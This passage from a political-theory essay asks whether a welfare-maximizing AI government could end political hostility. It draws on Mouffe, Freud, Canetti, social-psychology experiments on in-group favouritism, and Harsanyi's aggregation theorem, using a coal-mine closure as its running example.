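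Freud used the theory against the communist belief that hostility would disappear once people held wealth in common and everyone's needs were satisfied. His objection was psychological rather than economic, and he said that his own poverty in youth should clear him of any suspicion of indifference to inequality. He argued that abolishing private property would remove one instrument of aggression, but people would still differ in power and influence and would still be sexual rivals. The same objection applies to anyone who expects a welfare-optimizing AI government to end political hostility by making people healthier and richer. It isn't a reason to oppose those improvements, and Freud gave no way to estimate how much hostility would remain.

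He also wrote that "opposition is not necessarily enmity", which is very close to Mouffe's distinction between adversaries and enemies. His remark about Rome is less useful to her. Freud claimed that Christianity became intolerant of outsiders because it was founded on universal love, while religious intolerance was foreign to the Romans, whose state was not. The history is doubtful, since Roman officials persecuted Christians. But a defender of AI government could use his reasoning to argue that a state that asks its citizens for taxes and obedience, but not love, would give them less reason to hate anyone.

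### If Freud was wrong

Freud supported all this with clinical cases, history and anecdotes. He admitted that nobody could yet measure libido. He traced the bond with the leader back to a prehistoric horde under one violent male and quoted, with good humour, a critic who had called this hypothesis a "Just-So Story". Mouffe's case would be weak if all of it depended on this hypothesis.

In *Democratic Politics and Conflict*, Mouffe starts from what she and Laclau call "radical negativity", the idea that something always prevents a society from becoming a complete and unified whole. Neither this view nor her idea of the constitutive outside requires a theory of instincts. A 2016 Public Seminar essay on her book *Agonistics* points out that racists and nationalists present the boundary between "us" and "them" as a fact of nature, whereas Mouffe insists that people construct it and could have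 drawn it elsewhere.

This part of the argument holds without Freud, but it supports a narrower conclusion. A decision to close the mine rules out a future in which the mine stays open, even if nobody in the town cares. Mouffe needs some psychology to explain why 2,000 people stand outside a ministry shouting, although her account of how people learn what to feel through practices may be enough.

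The displacement claim is more vulnerable to doubts about Freud's aggressive instinct. On one reading, people have a supply of aggression that must come out elsewhere if democratic politics does not absorb it. Without Freud's instinct, there is no reason to believe this. Mouffe's own explanation, that people turn to ethnic or religious identities when parties offer them nothing to identify with, requires only a need to belong. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a country with lively choirs, churches and sports clubs but no real party contest. If people need an outlet for aggression, hostility should still build up there unless these groups also give them someone to fight, whereas the groups might be enough to prevent it if people only need to belong.

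### Federn's society without a father

The Viennese psychoanalyst Paul Federn offered an alternative to Freud's emphasis on the leader. A later essay in Public Seminar discusses his *On the Psychology of Revolution: The Fatherless Society* (1919), which he wrote as the Austro-Hungarian Empire collapsed and workers' councils appeared in the new Austrian republic. Federn argued that besides a son's feeling for his father, people carry within them a second social principle, that of a community of brothers, which is weaker but free of guilt and fear. He hoped that the councils could give this principle a lasting institutional form, so that people would identify with each other as equals without first submitting to anyone.

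Freud did not share this hope. He saw brothers mainly as rivals who cooperate by violently excluding somebody else. In 1930 he warned of "the psychological poverty of groups", a danger he saw in societies whose members identify chiefly with one another and whose leaders lack their proper importance. He thought the United States was a good place to study it.

The German psychoanalyst Alexander Mitscherlich returned to the question in 1963. According to Public Seminar, he agreed with Federn that the father was disappearing, but found jealous and aggressive siblings instead of the new political forms Federn had expected. He thought workers' councils had so often ended in the worship of a brutal leader because people were defending themselves against the anxiety caused by the father's disappearance.

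Laclau took a position between Freud and Federn. He thought a group's relationship to its leader depended on the distance between people's egos and their ego ideal. When the distance is great, the group puts its leader far above itself, as in Freud's account. When it is small, the leader is also a member and takes part in the mutual identification. Public Seminar cites the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who observed that fascist leaders often present themselves as ordinary people, a kind of "little big man". A leader who seems close to the people may therefore be no more democratic than a distant one.

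Popa and Reynolds, in *Ambivalent Identifications*, also reject the idea that the only choice is between a leader and disorder. They distinguish idealization, in which people worship an object and stop developing, from sublimation, in which they turn a drive towards new achievements. They think that whether a group helps its members sublimate depends on how the group works, and that strengthening churches or schools is not enough.

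This dispute affects what we should expect if a machine replaced the politicians. If Freud was right, the groups that had formed around those politicians might fall apart, as an army does when it loses its general. If Federn was right, the miners could go on identifying with each other through the union hall and the brass band, without a leader. The history of the councils partly supports both men, since people did form groups of equals, but the groups often did not stay equal for long.

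### Canetti's crowd

Canetti, a novelist who later won the Nobel Prize in Literature, explained crowds through the fear of being touched, without appealing to a father or a shared ideal. According to Canetti, people fear nothing more than the touch of something unknown, which is why they build houses, keep their distance in the street and apologize for brushing against a stranger. The fear turns into its opposite only in a dense crowd, where people pressed together on all sides stop noticing who is touching them and feel relief.

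Canetti called the decisive moment the "discharge". Before it, many people may be standing in a square, but they are not yet a crowd. In the discharge they all lose their differences of rank, property and status and feel equal. Canetti thought this feeling rested on an illusion, because afterwards people go home to their separate houses and keep their possessions and names. The crowd can therefore last only as long as new people keep joining it. He listed four attributes that every crowd has to some degree: it wants to grow, its members are equal, it loves density, and it needs a direction, which can be almost any goal it has not yet reached.

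An "open" crowd has no limit on its growth and soon falls apart. A "closed" crowd, such as a congregation, accepts a boundary and gives up growth for permanence. Its members can bear to part because they expect to meet again in the same building. Canetti remarked that a man listening to a sermon would be astonished, perhaps indignant, to learn that the number of listeners satisfied him more than the sermon did.

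For Freud, the demand for equality begins in a child's envy, while Canetti claimed that it draws its energy from the experience of equality in a crowd. *Crowds and Publics*, by the political theorist Jodi Dean (2017), develops Canetti's point. People in a crowd feel equal because they belong together, not because they are measured by one standard, as a law can do with people who remain very different. This resembles Mouffe's objection to the aggregative model, since a system that gave every citizen's preferences exactly the same weight would apply an equal standard without providing the equality felt in a crowd. Dean thinks a crowd makes room for a political actor to appear, but does not think it can govern or is such an actor by itself.

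### Two crowds that keep each other alive

A crowd that must keep growing cannot last on its own. Canetti thought the one reliable way to preserve it was to set a second crowd against it, and he called the pair a double crowd. As long as each side watches and listens for the other, neither can break up before the other does. The two may be rivals in a game, where people try hard to avoid shaming their own side, or enemies in a war, where they defend their lives. Each must believe that it is roughly as strong as the other, because the members of a side that loses hope will run.

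The two crowds need not be hostile. Canetti retells the report of Jean de Léry, a French traveller who attended a feast of the Tupinambá in Brazil in 1557. About 200 women, shut in one house, heard the men singing in another and answered their cries, leaping and screaming for a quarter of an hour. The two crowds could not see each other, and each excited the other without enmity. This supports Mouffe's view that a we–they relation can stay peaceful, and it goes a little further, because here the "we" wish the "they" well.

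These examples also invite the objection that Canetti ignores history. He called the crowd a "universal phenomenon", and he used cases from the Hindu Kush, the Amazon and Madagascar to show that women everywhere had danced while their men were at war. If crowds are the same in all times and places, his theory cannot explain why Germans became Nazis in the 1930s and not in the 1890s, or help a government predict which of its policies will bring people onto the streets.

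The objection applies to much of the book but not to all of it. Canetti argued that the growth of cities had made open crowds more common. He also gave a historical explanation of Nazi antisemitism. During the German inflation of the 1920s, the mark fell to a billionth of its former value, and people who had measured their own worth by their savings felt worthless too. They wanted something they could treat as worth even less, and Hitler offered them the Jews. Canetti suspected that the inflation was necessary for what followed, but one sequence of events cannot establish this. Still, his account gives a different cause of displaced hostility from Mouffe's. The Germans he describes had lost their standing, and a wider choice of parties would not have restored it.

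### Parliament as a battle without killing

Canetti applied the double crowd to politics in a few pages on parliament. In his view, a two-party parliament uses the psychology of opposing armies. During the English Civil War, the two sides had real armies. Afterwards they kept fighting but stopped killing, and they settled each battle by counting votes. A commander tries to have more men than the enemy at the decisive point, and a parliamentary vote shows which side has more.

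If one party has 360 members and the other 240, everyone can predict the result of a vote. Canetti insists that knowing these numbers "beforehand is not enough", because the actual vote is the moment when the two sides measure themselves against each other. He sees the vote as what remains of the original deadly clash. The threats and insults that come before it are part of the same fight, which ends with the count.

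Canetti did not think that a majority was more likely to be right, or that anybody had ever really believed so. The members of the losing party accept the decision because they admit defeat, and they can do so because they keep their opinions, seats and lives, and look forward to many more battles. The system depends on this immunity, and he wrote that it collapses as soon as it admits anyone who is prepared to reckon with the death of another member.

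Popular elections follow the same pattern on a larger scale. In Canetti's example, one candidate has 17,562 votes and the other 13,204, and in a real battle the larger number would have won. People may abuse the other candidate as much as they like during the campaign, but the moment of voting, the sealed boxes and the count are almost sacred. Canetti's reason is that people renounce killing when they vote, so anyone who falsifies the figures brings back the threat of it.

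Canetti considered the objection that many parliaments have more than two parties, and replied that each vote still comes down to two numbers, and everyone must accept the decision of the side with the larger one. That is true of a vote on a single bill, but it fits less well when five parties win seats and then spend three months negotiating a coalition, because no one side has beaten another.

*Masa y metamorfosis* (Lorente Martínez, 2025) discusses how Mouffe uses Canetti's account of parliament in *On the Political*, where she finds in it an "agonistic" view of the institution. On his reading, she sees in parliament the change she wants, from violence between enemies to confrontation in a shared space. Freud had given her reasons to think that hostility was always possible, and Canetti described an institution in which people could express it without killing each other.

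Canetti's conditions are less demanding than Mouffe's. Her adversaries share an allegiance to liberty and equality, whereas his members of parliament need only be sure that nobody will kill them and that they will fight again. This partly answers Jones's complaint that Mouffe does not explain why enemies would accept common rules. They might accept them because the losers survive and can fight again. But Canetti also mentions a feeling of kinship that makes people reluctant to kill their countrymen. Where two communities feel no kinship and each expects the other to drive it out, his account offers little more help than hers.

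Lorente Martínez stresses that for Canetti, parliament remains a place of power. Canetti thought every command contained a threat of death, however remote, and left a "sting" in the person who obeyed it. Parliament keeps the parties from killing each other, but it still issues commands to everyone else. Replacing it with a machine would not remove the commands, and it might remove the battle between the parties that makes them easier to accept.

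### What an inferred preference would leave out

Canetti wrote about parliaments and elections, so applying his account to an AI government is an inference. If voting is a substitute for fighting as well as a way to learn what people want, a system that worked out their preferences without a vote would lose that substitute, even if it worked them out correctly.

Suppose an AI government infers from people's messages, purchases and past behaviour that 55 percent of the country wants to keep the coal mine open and 45 percent wants to close it, and that a referendum would have produced exactly the same figures. In a referendum, the losers would have spent weeks campaigning, gathered to hear the count, and learned at a known hour that they had lost. They could then start preparing for the next one. Under the AI government, they receive an announcement. Nobody has defeated them, so they have nothing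 to concede, and those who believe they are the majority have had no chance to test that belief.

Better data would not fix this, because the missing element is something people do, and a more accurate estimate of how they would have done it cannot replace it. Canetti's account adds a reason why the popular authorization Innerarity asks for might have to be a contest.

The inference, like the complaint that nobody asked the citizens, is weaker against a system that polls every citizen each week than against one that maximizes measured welfare. But if the polling system changed its policy whenever the poll results changed, no count would end the battle, and each camp would have to stay mobilized as long as the other did, like Canetti's two crowds. The system could solve this problem by setting a date for a vote, allowing a campaign and promising to obey the result, but the decision would then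 come from a referendum run by a computer.

An aggregative theorist has a simpler explanation for the peace that follows elections. Each side learns from the vote how strong the other is, and the losers accept the result because they expect to do worse by fighting than by waiting for their next chance. If that is all a vote does, a forecast that everyone trusts could have the same effect. Parliaments still vote when everybody knows the result, as Canetti would expect, but the law usually requires them to, and members sometimes rebel at the last minute. A better test would compare people who lose a binding ballot with people who learn from a trusted estimate that they are in the minority. If both groups complied equally readily, that would be evidence against Canetti's claim.

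Contests also create some of the hostility that they end. Canetti himself says that a party's purpose is to keep its members' will and conviction alive. Without a campaign, many of the 45 percent might never have thought of themselves as a camp. Central banks set interest rates without a popular vote, and few people riot over the result. The comparison is imperfect, because an elected parliament can usually change the law that governs the bank, but it suggests that a government can settle many questions without a contest. The case for holding one is most convincing where two camps already exist, as they would in a coal region facing closure, and much less so for a change in the rules on food labelling.

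### Whether sport could take over the function

If people need a contest, a government might give them one that does not interfere with policy. Canetti offers some support for this, because he thought modern sport had solved several of the crowd's problems. Spectators know how long they will be together but not what will happen, and they have many chances to shout. The end is less painful because they expect it, and the losing side can hope for revenge in another match. He also believed that regular religious ceremonies "supplant needs for something harsher and more violent". Freud's remarks on minor differences also support the idea, since a football match between two neighbouring towns is a largely harmless outlet for their rivalry.

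Sport seems able to supply the crowd, the rival crowd and the safe defeat, but it decides nothing outside the game. Canetti notes that the spectators in an arena turn their backs to the city and, while they are there, do not care what happens in it. The miners were angry about their pit, and they could enjoy Saturday at the stadium and find on Monday that the government still meant to close it.

On Mouffe's account of practices, the miners need not be less aggressive on Monday, because joining in a contest teaches people what to feel and may strengthen the feeling. Someone who thinks of aggression as a quantity might instead expect the contest to use some of it up. The haka, the Maori dance that Canetti discusses at length, shows how much the feeling depends on the occasion. A nineteenth-century witness thought that in wartime it must heighten the hatred between the two sides, but Maori groups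 also danced it to greet friends and to mourn a chief.

Sporting crowds can be violent too. Dean draws on the writer Bill Buford's description of English football terraces in the late twentieth century, where people stood so close together that they felt each shot at goal through the bodies around them. Some of these fans beat and knifed people and smashed property. Dean attributes crowd violence more to architecture, ticketing and transport than to spontaneous anger, so a government could reduce it by better design. Canetti, however, thought no institution could be relied on to contain a crowd for ever.

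A closer imitation of politics would keep elections and parliamentary debates as ceremonies while the AI system governed. This might work for a while if people believed that the results counted. Once they knew otherwise, they would have little reason to treat the ballot boxes as sacred or to accept that the count had ended the conflict. In Canetti's account, a vote binds everyone who has taken part to the majority's decision, which a ceremonial election could not do. The government could give elections real consequences by letting voters decide what happens to the mine, or how to weigh jobs against clean air, and having the AI system carry out their decision, but the system would then no longer have authority over those questions.

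## Whether a "we" needs a "they"

Canetti thought a crowd lasts longest when it faces another crowd, and Freud thought love unites people only while somebody remains outside to receive their aggression. Mouffe's similar-sounding premise that every "we" needs a "they" can mean three things. The contrast claim is that people can define a group only by distinguishing it from something else. The outsider claim adds that this something else must be other people. The hostility claim adds that members tend to turn against those people.

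Mouffe accepts the contrast claim, and she relies on the outsider claim when she argues that a consensus including everyone is impossible. She says only that hostility can always develop, but her warnings about what happens when democracy neglects passions would matter much less if hostility rarely developed.

The contrast claim is hard to deny. If everyone and everything were a miner, we would learn nothing about someone from hearing him called a miner. The psychologist Gordon Allport doubted that groups need enemies, but he accepted in 1954 that a group must have some boundary, though those beyond it may be defined only as "others". The disagreement starts with the outsider claim.

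### Contrast without outsiders

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2005) rejects the outsider claim in *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, which examines two arguments that seem to support it. Hegel argues that I can see myself as a self only if someone else recognizes me as one, and that I must recognize that person in return. The philosopher Charles Taylor holds that a person's sense of self develops only in dialogue.

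Both arguments are about individuals. Abizadeh thinks that applying them to groups commits a compositional fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a whole must have the properties of its parts. An orchestra doesn't need a second orchestra to perform a symphony just because a violinist needs other musicians. Similarly, a miner may need other people to recognize him, but his workmates can do that, so it doesn't follow that miners as a group need a group of non-miners.

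Some groups need recognition from outside. A union can't bargain with an employer who refuses to deal with it, and a new state needs other states to accept its passports. But these needs come from what the union and the state are trying to do. A village choir doesn't need outside recognition, and its members may be just as attached to it.

Abizadeh also explains why the outsider claim seems obvious. Sovereignty has an internal side (supreme authority within a territory) and an external side (independence from other states), but people usually think of it as indivisible. Only the external side requires that other states exist. Because nationalism ties national identity to sovereignty, a nation also seems to need foreigners. Abizadeh regards these links as historical accidents. He argues that Schmitt confused the two sides when claiming that politics presupposes an other.

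He also accuses Mouffe of confusing difference with alterity. Difference, an idea she takes from Derrida, is a relation between terms that get their meaning from contrast with one another, while alterity involves an actual other. A country that disbanded its army would still have civilians as long as people remembered what soldiers were.

Abizadeh concludes that an identity shared by all humanity might face many obstacles, but is neither metaphysically impossible nor conceptually confused. This refutes the claim that a "we" logically requires outsiders. How people would come to feel such an identity is a separate question, and Mouffe's account of practices is more relevant to it than the ideas she borrows from Derrida.

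### A group's own past as its "they"

A group might define itself against its own past rather than against other people. *What Is the Other of Europe?* (Prozorov, 2014) discusses several scholars of international relations who take this view. Ole Wæver argued that Europe, as it integrated, defined itself against its own history of rival nation-states, a past that "should not be allowed to become its future". Thomas Diez thought this contrast was less likely to produce hostility than one with a neighbouring country, because people who fear their own history cannot place all the danger abroad.

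Alexander Wendt used the idea to defend his prediction that a world state is inevitable. A world state would have no neighbours, but its citizens could contrast it with the international anarchy that came before. Heikki Patomäki added that people can also imagine a future they hope to reach, look back from it at their present society, and define themselves by what they want to leave behind. His examples of groups that critically distanced themselves from their past are Germany after Nazism and South Africa after apartheid.

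The European Union's experience only partly supports this. Diez himself admitted that the contrast with the past was losing importance as Europeans again defined themselves against Islam, Russia, Turkey or the United States. Bahar Rumelili pointed out that a community can rely on its past alone only if everybody agrees on its boundaries, and Europe's are disputed. Pertti Joenniemi thought Europeans went back to defining themselves against outsiders as a result of success. Once they believed they had overcome their violent past, they could look down on countries that still seemed to be living in it.

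Prozorov goes further and argues, drawing on Alexandre Kojève's reading of Hegel, that a contrast in time always involves a contrast in space, because both belong to the same act by which a political subject rejects what exists and makes itself something else. Someone who does not share Kojève's view of history as a struggle for recognition has little reason to accept this philosophical argument. The European evidence supports the weaker conclusion that a union that has neighbours and must decide whom to admit will find it difficult to define itself by its past alone. A choir or Wendt's world state would not have that particular difficulty.

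### What Mouffe could answer

Mouffe could reply that the past has living supporters. After apartheid ended, some South Africans wanted it back, and a nation that defined itself against apartheid had to define itself partly against them. The same would happen with an imagined future, because some people would rather keep the present. The centrists she criticizes, who united against "the extreme right", seem to fit this pattern. So in politics, a contrast with a past or an imagined future will usually also be a contrast with some living people, even though it need not be.

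She could also limit the claim that a group needs outsiders to political groups. A choir can exist without opponents, but a party or movement wants to decide something for everyone, and any decision rules out options that other people preferred. This is probably her best answer, but it doesn't refute Abizadeh's logical point. If outsiders normally result from disagreement about policy, there might be none on a question where people happened to agree.

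However, even if every group needs outsiders, a national "we" could include every citizen, because foreigners could be the "they". So the need for outsiders doesn't imply that a country must be divided internally. To show that, Mouffe needs her separate argument that every social order shuts out alternatives that some citizens would have preferred. She tends to present the two arguments together, but only the second creates a problem for a government that wants all its citizens to feel they belong.

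### Favouritism between groups that mean nothing

Experiments can test the hostility claim. In the 1950s Muzafer Sherif divided boys at holiday camps into teams and set them against each other, and they became hostile. Tajfel and Turner (1979) noted that the camp authorities had organized this conflict and that its rules required one team to win and the other to lose. Henri Tajfel wanted to know whether people would discriminate without any such conflict.

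*Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig, Bundy and colleagues, 1971) reports experiments that removed almost everything that usually makes a group matter. In the second series, 48 Bristol schoolboys aged 14 and 15 looked at paintings by Klee and Kandinsky and said which they liked. The experimenters then told each boy that he was in the group that preferred Klee or the group that preferred Kandinsky, but they had assigned the groups at random. Each boy sat alone with a booklet and divided small sums of money between two others, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could not give himself any money.

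Each page of the booklet had a matrix of paired numbers, and the boy had to pick one column. These are five of the 13 columns in one matrix. The last two rows did not appear in the booklet.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for a boy in his own group | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Points for a boy in the other group | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Joint profit | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 44 |
| Lead of his own group | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |

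A boy who wanted the experimenters to pay out as much as possible would choose 19 points for the member of his own group and 25 for the member of the other group. So would a boy who only wanted his own group to get as much as possible. Choosing 7 and 1 makes sense only for a boy who wants his group to be as far ahead as possible, since it gives his own group's member 12 fewer points in exchange for a lead of 6.

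Across the matrices, joint profit had no significant effect on how the boys divided the money. Their own group's profit had an effect, but the clearest effect came from their attempt to make the difference between the groups as large as possible, even when their own group got less money as a result. More than 20 later experiments with variants of the procedure also found that people favour a group they have only just been put in.

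This is the best experimental evidence for the hostility claim, since the boys in the other group had done nothing to anybody. It is also disturbing for anyone who plans to govern by maximizing a total, because the total was what these boys cared about least. But the experiment can't show whether a boy would have become attached to his own group if there had been no other, because he always knew that there was a second group, even when he divided money between two members of the same group. The boys may also have been following a norm they had learned. Tajfel and his colleagues discussed a norm of behaviour towards outsiders that prevails in some societies, and English schoolboys were used to playing in teams. Or a boy might have favoured his own group because he expected its members to favour him when they filled in their booklets.

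It also matters that the boys were distributing gains, so the worst they could do to anyone was give him less. Brewer (1999) reports in *The Psychology of Prejudice* that the bias largely disappeared when later experimenters asked people to distribute costs or unpleasant outcomes instead. Most people seem more willing to leave an outsider with less than to make him suffer.

### Attachment and hostility measured apart

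The social psychologist Marilynn Brewer argues that researchers confused love of one's own group with hatred of others. The confusion goes back at least to the sociologist William Graham Sumner, who wrote in 1906 that comradeship within a group and war with its neighbours grow together. If he was right, the groups that think most highly of themselves should also keep the most distance from others.

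Brewer and Donald Campbell had tested this in a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, published in 1976. Almost all of the groups rated themselves above the others on qualities such as trustworthiness, friendliness and honesty. But how highly a group regarded itself had essentially no correlation with the social distance it kept from outsiders. One person told the researchers, "we have our ways and they have their ways".

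If the thirty groups are treated as a random sample, a correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.36 and 0.36. The sample is therefore too small to rule out a moderate link, but it does rule out one as tight as Sumner described. Studies of patriotism in other countries have also found that pride in one's nation and aggression towards others are distinct attitudes.

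All 30 groups had neighbours, so the study cannot show what a group without outsiders would be like. In *Us Without Them* (2006), Gaertner and colleagues argued that people's regard for their group comes from what happens among its members and can arise without any comparison with a second group. This fits everyday experience of families and work crews, whose members often grow close by depending on each other. The miners who collect money for a sick workmate's family, for example, can do so without thinking about ministers.

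Brewer explains people's attachment to their group by the human need for cooperation. People cannot survive without help from others, but someone who helps everybody will be exploited by those who never help in return. A group boundary reduces this risk because members can trust each other to return a favour, even when they are strangers. On this account, people use the boundary to judge whom they can rely on, and they may regard outsiders with indifference, sympathy or even admiration. The evolutionary explanation is hard to test, but the survey and laboratory findings do not depend on it.

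Favouritism can still do harm. Brewer cites studies in which people were less likely to help outsiders when the situation was ambiguous, less willing to give them the benefit of the doubt and more inclined to think them undeserving of public welfare. She concludes that much discrimination may occur because people keep their sympathy and trust for their own group, rather than because they hate outsiders. An official from the mining region could send every discretionary grant to the pit villages without feeling any ill will towards the fishing port down the coast.

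### Games that separate helping from harming

In many conflicts, people who fight for their group also hurt the other one, so an observer can't tell whether they wanted to help their own group or harm the other. In 2008 Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv published a game designed to separate the two motives. It has two groups of three players. Each player receives ten tokens, each worth two units of money if the player keeps it.

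A player can keep a token, which is worth two units, or put it into one of two pools. The first pool pays one unit to each of the three members of the player's own group, including the player. The second pays the same but also takes one unit from each member of the other group. A selfish player keeps every token, because putting one into a pool returns only one unit to the player. A player who wants to help the group can use either pool, since both give the group three units in total. Only a player who wants the other group to lose has a reason to choose the second.

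Players put almost all their contributions into the harmless pool. When group members could talk among themselves first, they contributed more to help their own side but no more to hurt the other. In a later experiment the groups played repeatedly, half after a period of peaceful coexistence and half after heightened conflict. Having the harmless pool available significantly reduced the conflict between them.

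The Bristol boys sacrificed money to get ahead of the other group, but these players mostly chose not to double their lead, even though it would have cost them nothing extra. The results probably differ because the players would have had to take money away from someone, while the boys only had to give less. This fits what happened when experimenters asked people to distribute costs.

Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, ran the game with football fans and supporters of political parties, whose groups were already rivals. Hostility was a lesser motive when expressing it meant actively harming the other group, but an important one when people could express it by withholding a benefit, especially where enmity between the groups was strong.

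This makes the laboratory evidence less comforting for a government. Much of ordinary politics is about who gets a benefit, so voters have many opportunities to express dislike in the way people find easiest, by withholding one. A voter who would never attack someone from the port might happily vote against a new hospital there.

The broadest evidence comes from *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014), a meta-analysis, or study that combines the results of many others. The researchers found that people cooperate more with members of their own group than with outsiders. The effect was small to medium, which by convention means between a fifth and half of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person dealing with a fellow member would be more cooperative than one dealing with an outsider about 56 to 64 percent of the time, compared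 with 50 percent if there were no effect.

The meta-analysis supported the view that this gap results from favouring one's own group rather than from a wish to put outsiders down. The gap was wider when both people knew each other's group than when only one did, and when they acted at the same time and so had to guess what the other would do. This suggests that people favour fellow members partly because they expect fairer treatment from them, as Brewer's account of trust predicts.

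Mouffe could fairly object that people in these experiments had only a few coins at stake. In her account, groups become enemies when they feel their existence is threatened. The experiments therefore count against Freud and Sumner more than against her. They leave little support for a general tendency to hate outsiders, but they did not test how people behave once they feel threatened.

### What turns attachment into hostility

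Brewer's answer on threat is close to Mouffe's. She cites a 1998 study of Black South Africans by John Duckitt and Thobi Mphuthing. Those who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes towards Afrikaners, the white group most closely associated with apartheid. But identification was unrelated to their attitudes towards English-speaking whites or whites in general. Duckitt and Mphuthing concluded that attachment to one's own group and hostility to another are linked where people perceive a conflict and are otherwise independent. The correlation alone cannot show whether attachment increased the hostility or the other way round.

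Morality can also make a group hostile to outsiders. As a group grows, its customs may come to seem like the only right way to live, and members then feel contempt for people who live differently. Contempt usually leads people to avoid each other, so two groups can despise each other for generations without fighting, but it becomes dangerous when they have to mix. This somewhat supports Mouffe's complaint about politicians who treat the divide with their opponents as one between good and evil, since both sides live in the same country and vote in the same elections.

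Political leaders can make each of these conditions worse. People who trust mainly their own group are easily persuaded to fear control by outsiders, and a leader who wants power has reason to persuade them. This is awkward for Mouffe, who wants parties to mobilize passions, because her parties would appeal to the same loyalties as the leaders Brewer worries about. Whether supporters continued to see the other side as adversaries rather than enemies would depend a good deal on what their parties told them about it.

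### An identity that includes everyone

All citizens can come to think of themselves as one people, as a ruler might hope. They will need something to contrast themselves with, but they can find it in their history or abroad, and they need not hate anybody. Such an identity may, however, be too weak to do what the ruler wants.

Brewer's theory of optimal distinctiveness explains why. People want to belong, but they also want to be different from others, and each need limits the other. Someone who feels isolated looks for a group to join, while someone who feels lost in a large group looks for a smaller one. Relatively small, distinctive groups satisfy both needs and so attract the strongest loyalty. For example, a miner might agree that he is a citizen like everybody else but make sacrifices only for the other miners at his pit.

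Allport hoped that loyalties could be concentric, with a person devoted to a family, a town, a nation and humanity at once. Brewer thinks this is possible when people do not see the interests of the smaller groups as conflicting. She doubts the popular remedy of giving rival groups a common goal. Cooperation requires trust, which rivals lack, so having to cooperate can make them more aware of their distrust. A common goal can also blur a boundary that members value. If the ruler merged the mining town and the port into one development district, both might resist even if both would gain.

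A common standard of success can also cause trouble. Two groups can each feel superior as long as they value different things, as when the miners value courage underground and people in the port value seamanship. Brewer argues that when groups adopt the same measure of worth, their search for a favourable comparison becomes a competition. This seems to imply, though she does not discuss it, that a welfare-optimizing AI government could create rivalry between towns by publishing their life satisfaction scores. It could keep the scores secret, but then citizens could not check its decisions.

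Brewer puts more hope in cross-cutting memberships. If the miners and the port workers belong to the same churches and support the same football club, people who are outsiders in one respect will be fellow members in another. The sociologist Lewis Coser argued in 1956 that many conflicts that cut across one another stabilize a society, because no single one involves the whole of a person's life. The danger is greatest when one division, such as religion, splits a society into two large camps and every other difference follows the same line.

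Brewer and her colleague Michael Silver asked more than 200 American students to name the five groups most important to their identity. Memberships in religious, ethnic, gender and political groups were essentially uncorrelated. Students who were more loyal to one of their groups also tended to be more loyal to the others, so they did not seem to experience these loyalties as competing. But students at one university in the 1990s are a poor guide to a whole country, and belonging to overlapping groups does not guarantee tolerance. A Catholic miner may count all Catholics and all miners as his people, or only other Catholic miners. In the second case, he sees more people as outsiders than he would if he belonged to just one of the groups.

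Mouffe's politics needs parties with clearly opposed programmes. Whether Brewer's warning about two camps counts against it depends on whether the parties divide people along the same lines as another group identity, such as religion. If each party has both Catholic and Protestant voters, the contest between left and right cuts across the religious division and gives people on opposite sides of it a reason to work together. If each religion has its own party, every election deepens the split. An AI government that ended party competition might therefore calm a country with religious parties, but where both parties draw voters from both religions, it would remove one of the ties that hold the two religions together.

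## How a welfare or preference maximizer would count group identity

A defender of a maximizing system can accept all this evidence about group loyalty and still reply to Mouffe, as an aggregative theorist would, that the calculation should include such loyalties. Economists have already built models that do this. They add identity utility, the part of a person's utility that depends on their group's standing, to the part that comes from the person's own goods. We can then use simple arithmetic to work out what a system that maximized the total would do.

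### Harsanyi's sum

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), he derived a measure of social welfare that is a weighted sum of individual utilities. These utilities are numbers that represent each person's preferences, including preferences between gambles.

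Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, restate the theorem for an AI system. They assume that each person's preferences, and the system's, obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Under these axioms, the value of a gamble is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. They also assume that people share the same beliefs about the probabilities, and that the system prefers x to y whenever everybody does. The system's utility function must then have the form

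U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

where the weights w stay the same whatever the outcome.

A case with two people shows roughly why. Suppose keeping the mine open gives a miner a utility of 1 and a neighbour 0, and closing it does the reverse. Deciding by coin toss gives each of them an expected utility of one half. If the system respects unanimity, it can judge the options only by the two people's utilities. If it also obeys the axioms, it must value the coin toss exactly halfway between the two outcomes. Only a weighted sum meets this requirement for every such gamble.

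Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal, because an impartial person would choose as if she were equally likely to be anyone in the society. But preferences have no common unit, so someone still has to decide how a miner's wish compares in strength with a neighbour's. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi proposed that we imagine being in each person's position with that person's own attitudes. He admitted that our biases would never quite disappear, and compared the task to that of a historian with strong political views who tries to be fair to the past. The comparison is hardest to make fairly when the two people belong to hostile groups.

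The theorem doesn't require people to be selfish. If a miner prefers a country in which miners are respected, that preference is part of his utility function, so the sum includes it.

### Identity inside the utility function

*Economics and Identity* (Akerlof and Kranton, 2000) adds this idea to the standard economic model. In the model, a person's utility depends on her own actions, other people's actions and her identity, or self-image. Her identity depends on the social categories she belongs to, how well she fits the ideal for them, and whether she and others behave as members of those categories should. She can therefore lose utility because of what another person does, even if her income and safety are unaffected.

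One example comes from a power plant, where a researcher worked among the coal handlers. Her male colleagues tossed her back and forth and tried, as a joke, to push her onto the conveyor belt. Akerlof and Kranton attribute this to the men feeling less like men when a woman did a "man's" job. They also described a similar case to 70 households in a telephone survey, and 84 percent thought this motive at least somewhat likely. The survey shows that people find the explanation plausible, but it doesn't establish that the explanation is correct.

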